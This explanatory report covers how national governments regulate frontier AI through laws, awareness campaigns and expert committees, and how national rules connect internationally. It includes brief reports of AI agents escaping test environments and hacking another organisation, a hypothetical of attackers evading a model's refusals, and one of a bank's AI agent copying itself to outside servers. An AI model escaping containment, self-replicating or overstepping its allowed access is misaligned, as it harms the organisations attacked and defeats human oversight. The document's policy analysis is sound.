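# How national governments can coordinate on AI risk through laws, awareness campaigns and expert committees

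## Why international action on AI risk depends on national governments

International coordination on AI risk is governments' joint effort to reduce the harms that advanced artificial intelligence can cause across borders. These harms include cyberattacks, help with building weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. Governments discuss them at the United Nations, at summits and in smaller groups, and have signed many declarations. But no worldwide authority can order a company to test an AI model, fine it for skipping the test or send inspectors into its data centre. Only states and, in Europe, the European Union (EU) can do that. International commitments therefore change little until governments carry them out at home.

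National governments have three main tools for addressing AI risk. They can pass laws that bind the companies developing AI, run campaigns that make hospitals, firms and the public aware of the risks, and set up expert committees that try to anticipate harms and report on them at home and abroad.

### Where the risk comes from and where it lands

Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time, together with the agents that run on them. An agent is a system that carries out a chain of actions by itself, such as logging into a server and changing files. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models.

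Where the frontier begins depends on the definition chosen. *Frontier AI Regulation*, from the research organisation GovAI, defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead drew the line at the largest training runs yet, which then meant about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or five times his figure for GPT-4. Size is only a rough measure of danger, but governments use it because they can know it before training starts, whereas they often learn what a model can do only once it exists.

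On either definition, there are few developers, and most of them are in two countries. Belfield reckoned that frontier regulation could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, cited an estimate of total AI investment of $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. But users, and the people a misused model can hurt, are all over the world. A criminal can use a Californian model to attack a clinic in Nairobi, even though the Kenyan government had no say in how carefully the company tested the model.

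Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this as his reason for wanting international safeguards, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. OpenAI had disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software, and Anthropic and Meta had since made similar admissions about their own models. The governments and companies behind the Paris call for AI safety and security also said that frontier models "transcend national borders", in a passage BetaKit quoted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

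A state that hosts frontier developers has direct power over them that other states lack. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration held back several American models in mid-2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. This power also affects safety work in other countries. Britain is a US ally, and its government's AI Security Institute has expert staff to test advanced models, but for a time the administration blocked American companies from giving the institute early access. It lifted that block on 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

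AI middle powers are states or regional unions that host no frontier AI developer but have influence as markets, rule-makers or negotiators. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a proposal by the commentators Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that these states pool their markets and admit only models that have passed mandatory testing and independent audits. This would give them leverage over companies they cannot license, provided enough of them kept to the agreement.

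### Who can give orders to whom

The world has many international bodies for AI but no supranational authority. An international body is an organisation, panel or network through which states cooperate but which cannot compel them. A supranational authority can make decisions that bind states or firms without each state's consent to each decision.

The EU is a regional exception because its members handed over part of their lawmaking power by treaty. Member governments pass most EU laws by a qualified majority, jointly with the European Parliament, so a government that loses the vote must still apply the result. An EU regulation also takes effect in every member state without a further vote in the national parliament. In some fields, including general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate and fine companies itself. Foreign companies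 that sell in the EU must follow these rules there, but the EU has no power over what other governments require in their own countries. Even inside the EU, national authorities do much of the daily enforcement.

The closest worldwide equivalent is the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member. *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (ChannelNews, 2026) reports that France brought AI before the Council on 23 September 2026. But the United States and China, the two main host states, are permanent members and can each veto a decision, so the Council cannot impose a rule on them that either rejects.

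Binding law, or hard law, consists of rules in effect that a court or regulator can enforce. Soft law consists of guidance, codes and declarations that state expectations without creating enforceable duties. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six US companies signed on 29 September 2026, is soft law. The companies volunteered to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team oversee those controls, to let an outside party assess them and to report the findings to a board committee. Soft law can later become binding, and the Center for AI Safety pointed out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord leaves room for turning these steps into legislation.

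A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, but as a rule it creates no duties for companies. After a government signs a treaty and its parliament ratifies it, lawmakers must still write a statute that turns the state's promise into duties for firms, and a regulator must get the staff and powers to check on them. A developer risks a penalty only after all these steps. The process can stall at any of them, so a country may be party to an AI agreement for years while nothing changes for the companies there.

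The main international bodies that deal with AI are the United Nations and its scientific panel, the international network of AI safety institutes, the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the G7, the G20, ASEAN and the African Union. They can assess risks, convene governments, recommend standards and run joint tests of models. For example, the UN panel issued a brief on the loss of human control in September 2026, according to *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) by WAM, the Emirati news agency. None of these bodies can order a developer to do anything, inspect its premises without consent or fine it.

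### The dispute over a worldwide authority

Many scientists and political leaders consider national governments' powers too weak to manage AI risk. When the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) appeared, its organisers argued that fragmented national efforts cannot manage a technology without borders and that only an international agreement can. A country's strict law protects it poorly if attackers can use a model from a country with a lax one. A government may also hesitate to pass a strict law if it expects its companies to fall behind foreign rivals.

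The usual model for a stronger body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Kerry and colleagues listed UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman among those who had called for a similar body for AI. In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published with 22 signatures, including those of the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards,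 enable verification and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability. Støre likened this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews's *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

By the end of October, LaForge and Orr were reporting that more than 30 political leaders had backed a call for an international AI agency. They very probably meant this statement, which had stayed open for signature. "Agency" is stronger than the signatories' own wording, though, which committed them to exploring an institution. As the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the original signatories. Not all of them necessarily oppose the idea.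 Britain's prime minister said he preferred to work on safety standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027.

On 13 October about 400 scientists also asked for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems skilled at hacking and to keep a registry of security incidents. The Brussels Times reported that Guterres, at a summit in Barbados, urged states to agree by the following year on a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

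Under Belfield's plan, each state would first regulate its own AI developers, requiring them to announce large training runs, describe their security, report on their data centres and hand over safety test results. An international agency would then align and monitor these national regimes. It would have leverage because only states with a certified regime could import the most advanced computer chips. The plan depends on a concentrated chip supply chain. Belfield found that one to three companies control many of its steps, whereas every sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has at least six manufacturers. He acknowledged that chip controls would lose much of their force if developers learned to build frontier models with far less computing power or to spread training over many small sites.

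Opponents say a worldwide authority would be unwise, unattainable, or both. Thierer (2023) raised both objections early on in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. He argued that many countries would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were developing them. He also thought worldwide controls could do harm by holding back useful inventions, restricting liberties or creating hostility between states. He preferred constant communication among governments and developers, backed by soft law.

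Kerry and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. They called it premature to consolidate governance while the technology changes so fast. They favoured many overlapping networks, so that one could make up for another's failure and governments could see which arrangements work. Their example was the internet, which has no central governing body and runs on standards from a loose set of organisations. They conceded that the internet is also a warning, because engineers had to add security and privacy to it afterwards.

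Events in 2026 support the objection about feasibility. President Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke against new global governance structures the next day. *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, an article on the Greek site Reporter.gr relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the states pressing hardest for safeguards mostly use AI from elsewhere, and that many analysts expect little of a global standards body without American and Chinese support. These events don't settle whether an authority would be a good idea if the two countries agreed to one. Kerry and colleagues were writing in February 2025, before AI agents had broken out of their tests and into other organisations' systems. Those incidents make a slow web of voluntary networks look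 less reassuring.

Whoever is right, states have to do the practical work. Belfield's agency would monitor domestic regimes, so it would have nothing to monitor in a country without one. The IAEA relies on governments in the same way, since they keep the accounts of nuclear material that its inspectors verify. Thierer wanted international bodies to coordinate national policies, and Kerry and colleagues expected much of the response to known risks to come at the national level.

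### How the three tools connect

Laws require companies to produce information and take precautions. Awareness campaigns make institutions able and willing to act on a warning. Expert committees turn scattered information into judgements that a government can share with other countries. Each tool is weak without the others. Experts have to guess if they have no reports, and a warning is wasted on a hospital that has never considered how to respond.

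In a hypothetical case, a company in country A is preparing to release a model that is unusually good at finding ways into the software hospitals use to keep patient records. Hospitals in country B use the same software, but B hosts no frontier developer.

A's law requires the company to test for this ability before release and give the results to the regulator. After the tests reveal the problem, the company programs the model to refuse such requests and alerts the maker of the hospital software, which writes a fix. B cannot regulate the company's laboratory, but it can require its own hospitals to report break-ins.

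The repair does nothing until hospitals install it, and installing it means taking patient records offline for a night. B's health ministry has spent the past year explaining to hospital managers how attackers use AI, running drills with paper records and giving out a number to call. Most managers therefore install the repair quickly. One manager who hasn't installed it yet notices strange logins and calls the number. A year earlier, she might have kept quiet to protect the hospital's reputation.

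Over the next month B's expert committee receives eleven such reports. Its members see that the break-ins follow a common pattern, estimate how many other hospitals are exposed, and write down how confident they are and why. B's government sends the assessment to A and to the international network through which both countries' institutes cooperate. Experts in A compare it with the company's test results, which B has never seen, and conclude that attackers have found a way around the model's refusals. The network can circulate that finding to every other member, but only A's regulator, acting under A's law, can order the company to fix the model.

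## What national laws require of AI developers and how much of it binds

A regulator can order a company to fix a dangerous model only if a law gives the regulator that power. The law must specify which models it covers, how developers must assess risks, what tests they must run, what they may not do and what happens if they break these rules. If lawmakers leave out one of these parts, the others become much less effective. For example, requiring developers to test a model achieves little if no official receives the results.

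*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of twenty AI middle powers, counting the EU as one and leaving out the United States and China. It found that only the EU and South Korea had laws in force that put binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models in every sector. Most of the others have published guidance, written rules for particular sectors or drafted bills that have not passed.

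### Which models the law covers

A law can use a measurable threshold or a written description to single out models, or it can let an authority designate them one by one. Either way, the regulator should be able to use facts about a model to decide clearly whether it qualifies.

The threshold is usually set in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, half of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, carries "systemic risk" and so falls under stricter duties. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models itself. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A developer that used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore have the stricter duties in the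 EU but not in South Korea.

Of the seventeen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI or a close equivalent, fifteen rely on a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. Such definitions leave room for dispute and can cover the wrong systems. Singapore's framework covers AI that generates content, so it includes a small image tool but excludes a powerful model that generates no content.

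Many rules also leave unclear whether they apply to the model or to the product that another firm builds on it, so a developer and its customer can each claim that the duty belongs to the other. Schwab and colleagues found that fifteen of the twenty binding instruments in their sample did not define the class of models. Definitions were more common in guidance and strategies, where a mistake has little consequence for a company.

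### Risk assessment and testing

In a risk assessment, a developer gathers what it knows about a model's abilities, likely users and possible failures, then records which harms could follow, how likely they are and what it will do about them. The assessment restrains the developer only if someone outside the company sees it and can respond.

Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues found require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 65 percent expressly do not. In 46 percent of all the provisions, a public authority rather than the developer does the assessment, and it has no access to the model before release. Fewer than a third of the provisions apply before release.

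Testing should supply stronger evidence, because testers give the model tasks, try to get around its safeguards and record what it does. But 90 of the 136 testing provisions in the sample allow organisations to assess themselves, and only 30 provide for an independent tester, sometimes as an alternative to self-assessment. Most provisions name a type of test without setting a pass mark.

Suppose a law requires developers to test whether their models help people make biological weapons. A developer asks its model fifty dangerous questions and gets useful answers to thirty. If the law sets no limit on the number of useful answers, the developer has complied and can release the model.

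Some of the most informative tests rarely appear in the rules. Human uplift testing measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, which is the central question about weapons. It appears in only two provisions in the sample, one in an EU code of practice and one in a British document. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear four times, three of them in an assessment framework for government agencies in New South Wales.

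### Prohibitions

Lawmakers can ban a use of AI, a capability or an outcome. A regulator can check for a capability before release but can enforce a ban on a use or an outcome only after someone has broken it. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 concern uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None of the 127 specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

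A ban also needs someone to notice when a company breaks it. More than half of the prohibitions don't assign anyone to do this. The problem is most common among absolute bans, the strictest kind, where 27 of 39 specify no means of detection. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to where the bans appear. Absolute bans are usually in criminal codes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary policing, while conditional bans tend to be part of regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

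Governments have mostly banned things that older laws already dealt with, such as manipulation and harm to children. The sample contains one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking abilities. Defence and national security law, which the study excluded, may contain others. The EU's newest ban also covers harms that older laws already dealt with. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown.

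### How the EU enforces its rules on developers

Effective enforcement requires evidence of a breach, an authority with the power to act on it and a sanction severe enough to affect a rich company. The EU has come closest to having all three. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

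The EU AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, share certain information with authorities and with firms that build on the models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They don't have to use outside testers.

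To enforce the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can first require a developer to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to show compliance. Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies, so the 3 percent limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

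The AI Office can also learn of breaches from sources other than the company itself. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the Commission had opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build on other companies' models.

The office used its powers within weeks. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gave 29 August, which was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. Some requests concerned the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models, and a Commission vice-president reportedly confirmed that these went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training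 data. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These early enforcement steps don't yet show whether the Commission would take a major model off the market.

The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

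The main change for those developers is who supervises them. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. One office can therefore examine both a model and the chatbot its developer makes from it. The European Parliament noted that the Commission must give the office adequate staff, money and technical resources. Schwab and colleagues cite an earlier warning that the office had too few resources for its mandate, which could leave developers to decide in practice what compliance means.

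The most detailed instructions for developers are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that they do. Only an official technical standard could create one, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it. Meta still has to obey the Act, but the Commission would have to base any case against Meta on the Act's general wording.

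### South Korea's narrower law

South Korea's Framework Act on AI (the AI Basic Act) took effect in January 2026. It requires "AI business operators", which include both companies that develop models and those that deploy them, to assess and manage risk. An Enforcement Decree, a government regulation under the Act, contains the compute threshold and its accompanying conditions. Korea is the only country in Schwab and colleagues' sample that wrote such binding duties on its own initiative, since those in France and Germany come from EU law.

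The Korean rules are weaker in several ways. They refer to infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but name no catastrophic risk such as weapons or loss of control. The Act does not apply to AI solely for national defence or security, and the decree determines the scope of that exemption. The law also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, although the government was consulting on a notice for the largest models in mid-2026. Schwab and colleagues concluded that only the EU connected risk assessment to enforceable follow-up.

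It is also uncertain how far Korea requires developers to test their models. Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of the Act as a binding testing duty on the company that built the model, but they write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. These statements conflict, so it is safer to cite Korea as an example of a duty to assess risks than of a duty to test models.

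### State laws and voluntary promises in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. In late November 2026, Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, described several bipartisan proposals in Congress. They would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law.

Some states have acted instead. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. A regulator can easily check whether a company has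 published a framework, but judging whether it is strict enough is much harder, and a duty to publish largely lets the company decide how strict to make it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has gone further on verification. Its SB 315 will require developers to have an independent compliance audit every year from 2028. Connecticut chose a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026).

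The White House accord is voluntary and lacks most elements of a law. It covers only the six companies that signed it, and the promised steps include no prohibition or penalty. The administration also runs voluntary testing for certain frontier models under a June 2026 executive order.

The US government can still act forcefully without an AI statute, as it did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. But it can use such controls to stop a release without telling the developer beforehand which tests to run or what results would be acceptable.

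### China, Britain, Brazil and Japan

China regulates AI one kind of service or output at a time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies on generative AI services (2023), labels for AI-generated content (2025) and AI that imitates human interaction (April 2026). A May 2026 document on AI agents is titled "Implementation Opinions", a form that Chinese agencies normally use for policy direction rather than enforceable duties. China's rules depend mainly on what a company offers to users, whereas the EU, Korea and California apply their strictest duties according to the computing power behind a model.

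Britain has no general AI law. Its online safety and criminal statutes contain twelve binding provisions on general-purpose AI, but none puts a duty on a model's developer. According to a September 2026 commentary on Mondaq, the government had hinted at an AI bill for some time without publishing a consultation. That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing rules patchy and confused, and asked for a new law and an independent oversight body.

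British testing of frontier models is voluntary, so no law required Anthropic to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute before release. Anthropic did not submit it, which was a first for a major model, according to the commentary. The temporary US block on early access may have left Anthropic no choice.

Brazil's comprehensive AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would place duties on developers, but it was still in committee on 30 July 2026, more than three years after its introduction. Brazil's existing binding rules on AI are in criminal, judicial and electoral instruments. One instrument requires courts to assess the AI systems they use.

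Japan has passed a law to promote AI research and use, and published the latest version of its AI guidelines for business in March 2026. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese provision on general-purpose AI. Kenya, Nigeria and Chile have drafted bills that would impose duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

The study by Schwab and colleagues is a working paper from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society. The jurisdictions they chose, which include Britain, India, Singapore, Kenya and Brazil, came from nine regional groups and hosted no frontier developer. The sample is not random, so its percentages do not describe the world as a whole.

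Five researchers searched laws, regulations, official guidance, strategies and bills between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that dealt with risks specific to it. From these they extracted every provision on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting, usually with one record per section of a document. They recorded who had to act, at what stage, and whether the provision was in binding law. If a completed search found no provision, they recorded that too. They used a language model to help find and code most of the provisions, and checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

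The result was 382 provisions in 101 documents. Of these provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, with 26 and 18, followed by Britain with 12 and Korea with 8.

Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own in force. The paper names nine: France, Germany, Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa. The tenth is presumably the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions apply in a financial free zone in Dubai. France and Germany are on the list only because the study counted EU law separately. Developers that sell there are subject to the EU AI Act, so the number of jurisdictions with no binding rules that apply nationwide is closer to eight.

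Testing shows the clearest gap between how many provisions exist and how many are binding. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on testing, but only six of the 136 provisions are binding. Four of those six require someone to carry out a test or check. By the study's count, two of the four, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Korea's disputed Article 30, apply to the company that built the model. The other two concern checks that the European Commission's AI Office performs itself and audits of AI in Brazilian courts.

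The researchers took several of their categories from the EU AI Act, so the EU covers them best, as expected. They acknowledged this and tried to reduce the effect by accepting broader definitions and a lower threshold for systemic risk. The pattern remained when they repeated the main analysis without the twelve documents that define generative AI but none of the wider features of general-purpose AI.

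A more serious limitation is that a document's legal form does not always show how much force it has. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI creates no legally enforceable duty. But companies that want to sell to the government must complete check sheets, and must go through verification before release and again after a major update to the model. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study codes this guideline as soft law, although a supplier that ignores it may lose its largest customer.

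There are similar cases elsewhere. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. In Chile, chatbots on commercial sites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, despite initial resistance from industry. The 22 percent figure therefore measures legal form well but probably understates how many rules companies feel they must follow. However, these examples mostly concern suppliers, banks and shops, so they give little reason to think that guidance compels a frontier developer in another country to change how it trains a model.

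### Readiness in 24 countries

A November 2026 assessment by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, covers what companies, researchers and the public do as well as what governments require. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who chairs the EU's scientific panel on AI. Most of the writers came from Chinese institutions, and the contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, along with European and other non-Chinese experts.

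The assessment covers 24 countries, including the United States and China. Thirteen are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to rate each country on 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions, with tiers of S (the highest), A, B, C and D.

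On the indicator for laws and policies, a country's tier depends on enforcement as well as rules. A country with only a national strategy and ethical principles gets a C, and one with a binding AI rule gets a B. An A also requires that the country's authorities have investigated or acted against a particular AI product. An S requires, among other things, a comprehensive law, mandatory duties for general-purpose or similar models, and a decision against a product.

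The World Internet Conference treats S and A ratings as signs of relatively stable arrangements. The percentages below are the share of ratings in those two tiers. For example, the first dimension has four indicators, so the 24 countries received 96 ratings, and about half were S or A.

| Dimension | Ratings of S or A | Most common strength | Most common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources and capacity to carry out policy (7) |
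| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying and tracking risks (16) | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies and standards work (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
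| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Permissions and traceability for AI agents (about a third of countries) | Governance of data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Governments have done more to set up institutions and write standards than to control what companies release. Only five countries had stable arrangements for limiting or stopping the deployment of risky systems. Richer countries were more prepared overall, but countries with similar readiness often had different strengths.

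The assessment relies on public information up to 31 August 2026, so a country that publishes little may look less prepared than it is. The researchers warned that a lack of evidence for an arrangement does not prove that it doesn't exist. They published no overall scores or ranking of countries. Company reports and model tests count towards some of the ratings, so a country may also be rated higher for having active AI companies, whatever its government does. A rating therefore cannot show how much of a country's readiness the law requires.

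### Whether to legislate early

The strongest reason to legislate early is that some duties work only before a release. A government can't require a test of a model's hacking abilities after criminals have started using them. Voluntary arrangements also fail when a company declines to take part, as Meta did with the EU code. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code had little influence because the major frontier developers had not signed it. Delay also leaves companies without clear instructions, so they build their own compliance systems, which become expensive to align later.

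Supporters of the EU's law apply the same reasoning to enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that wrote to the Commission in July, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident.

Critics reply that early laws age quickly and may not survive political pressure. Lawmakers wrote many of the current definitions for models several steps behind today's. The EU postponed its high-risk rules before they had taken full effect. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different digital law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers EU enforcement against frontier developers politically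 fragile for such reasons. Copying a foreign law can also fail at home. Chile based its bill closely on the EU's, but academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings.

Some of these problems have practical solutions. Korea, for example, put its compute threshold in a decree, which a government can usually change faster than a statute. Political pressure is harder to address, because a better-drafted law does not make a government more willing to fine a powerful ally's companies.

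The main alternative is to use existing regulators. A bank supervisor knows the banks, has powers over them and can raise AI risks at its next inspection without waiting for parliament. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, four financial documents from the UAE, Korea, Britain and Israel contain 15 of the 55 guidance provisions backed by an enforcement power. One expert on Chile argued that such regulators keep pace with technology better than a legislature can, but accepted that they have less democratic legitimacy.

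But these regulators can act only on firms they already supervise, and often only on the harms they were set up to prevent. Suppose a bank's AI agent begins copying itself to outside servers, without leaking customer data, interrupting payments or moving money suspiciously. The bank's usual reporting duties might not apply. The supervisor also has no authority over the laboratory that trained the model. Only four of the 97 sector-specific provisions in the sample provide for evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable.

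Voluntary commitments can at least cover work inside the laboratory. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models before release under agreements with developers, and both sides can change the tests as models improve. Tam notes that the likelihood and timing of the most serious AI risks remain uncertain, which is a reason not to write detailed duties into law too soon. Some also worry that large companies may welcome regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was deeply suspicious of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules.

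A revenue threshold like California's partly addresses that worry by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties. Voluntary testing has a more basic weakness because the developer controls access. Testers report inconsistent access to models, often for days rather than weeks. If they find something alarming, they usually cannot stop the release.

Schwab and colleagues therefore see a smaller step that governments could take without a comprehensive AI law or an international agreement. Many states can already test models, and they could attach legal consequences to the results. The British parliamentary committee's proposal to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing is a move toward this. It would change little, though, unless the new law also required developers to submit their models and gave someone the power to act on the results.

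## How national rules are joined across borders

Governments can close the gaps between strict and lax national laws in four ways. They can admit foreign products to their markets only if they meet certain conditions. They can accept each other's tests and certificates, which is called mutual recognition. They can pass laws that take effect only once other states have passed equivalent ones. They can also agree on a shared text that each state then turns into national law.

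National parliaments pass the laws in every case, so none of these routes needs a supranational authority. But each government needs a reason to act when others might not.

### Why states wait for each other

Suppose ten identical states are considering the same safety rule for AI developers. Adopting it costs a state 3 units in enforcement and lost business. Each adoption makes the world a little safer, which is worth 1 unit to every state, whether or not that state has adopted the rule.

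A state that adopts alone gives up 3 and gains 1, a net loss of 2. Adopting leaves it 2 worse off however many others have already adopted, so each government does best by waiting. If all ten adopted, however, each would end up with 7.

| States that have adopted | Result for each adopter | Result for each state outside | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | -2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
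| 4 | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 35 |
| 10 | 7 | – | 70 |

Suppose each state passes the rule as a conditional law, with a clause that suspends it until four states have passed it. The rule imposes no burden while it is suspended, so no government takes a risk by going first. Once the fourth parliament passes it, the rule takes effect in all four countries and each ends up with 1. If one of them repeals it, the clause suspends the rule in the other three. The state that left drops from 1 to 0, so none of the four gains by leaving.

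A fifth state has no such reason to join. It gets 4 by staying outside but would get only 2 by joining, because it would gain 5 and lose 3. The agreement therefore stops at four members, and the ten states together get 28 of a possible 70.

Raising the threshold to ten would make every state choose between 7 and 0, but the states probably couldn't stick to it. If nine had passed the law and the tenth refused, the nine could amend the clause, go ahead without the tenth and get 6 each. The tenth would foresee this and refuse. The same problem arises at every threshold down to five. At four, the threat not to go ahead is believable, because three states would get nothing by going ahead alone.

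The economist Scott Barrett developed this kind of reasoning in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No outside authority enforces a treaty, so he looked for agreements that would last because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He concluded that such an agreement can't hold many members when full cooperation would achieve much more than states achieve separately.

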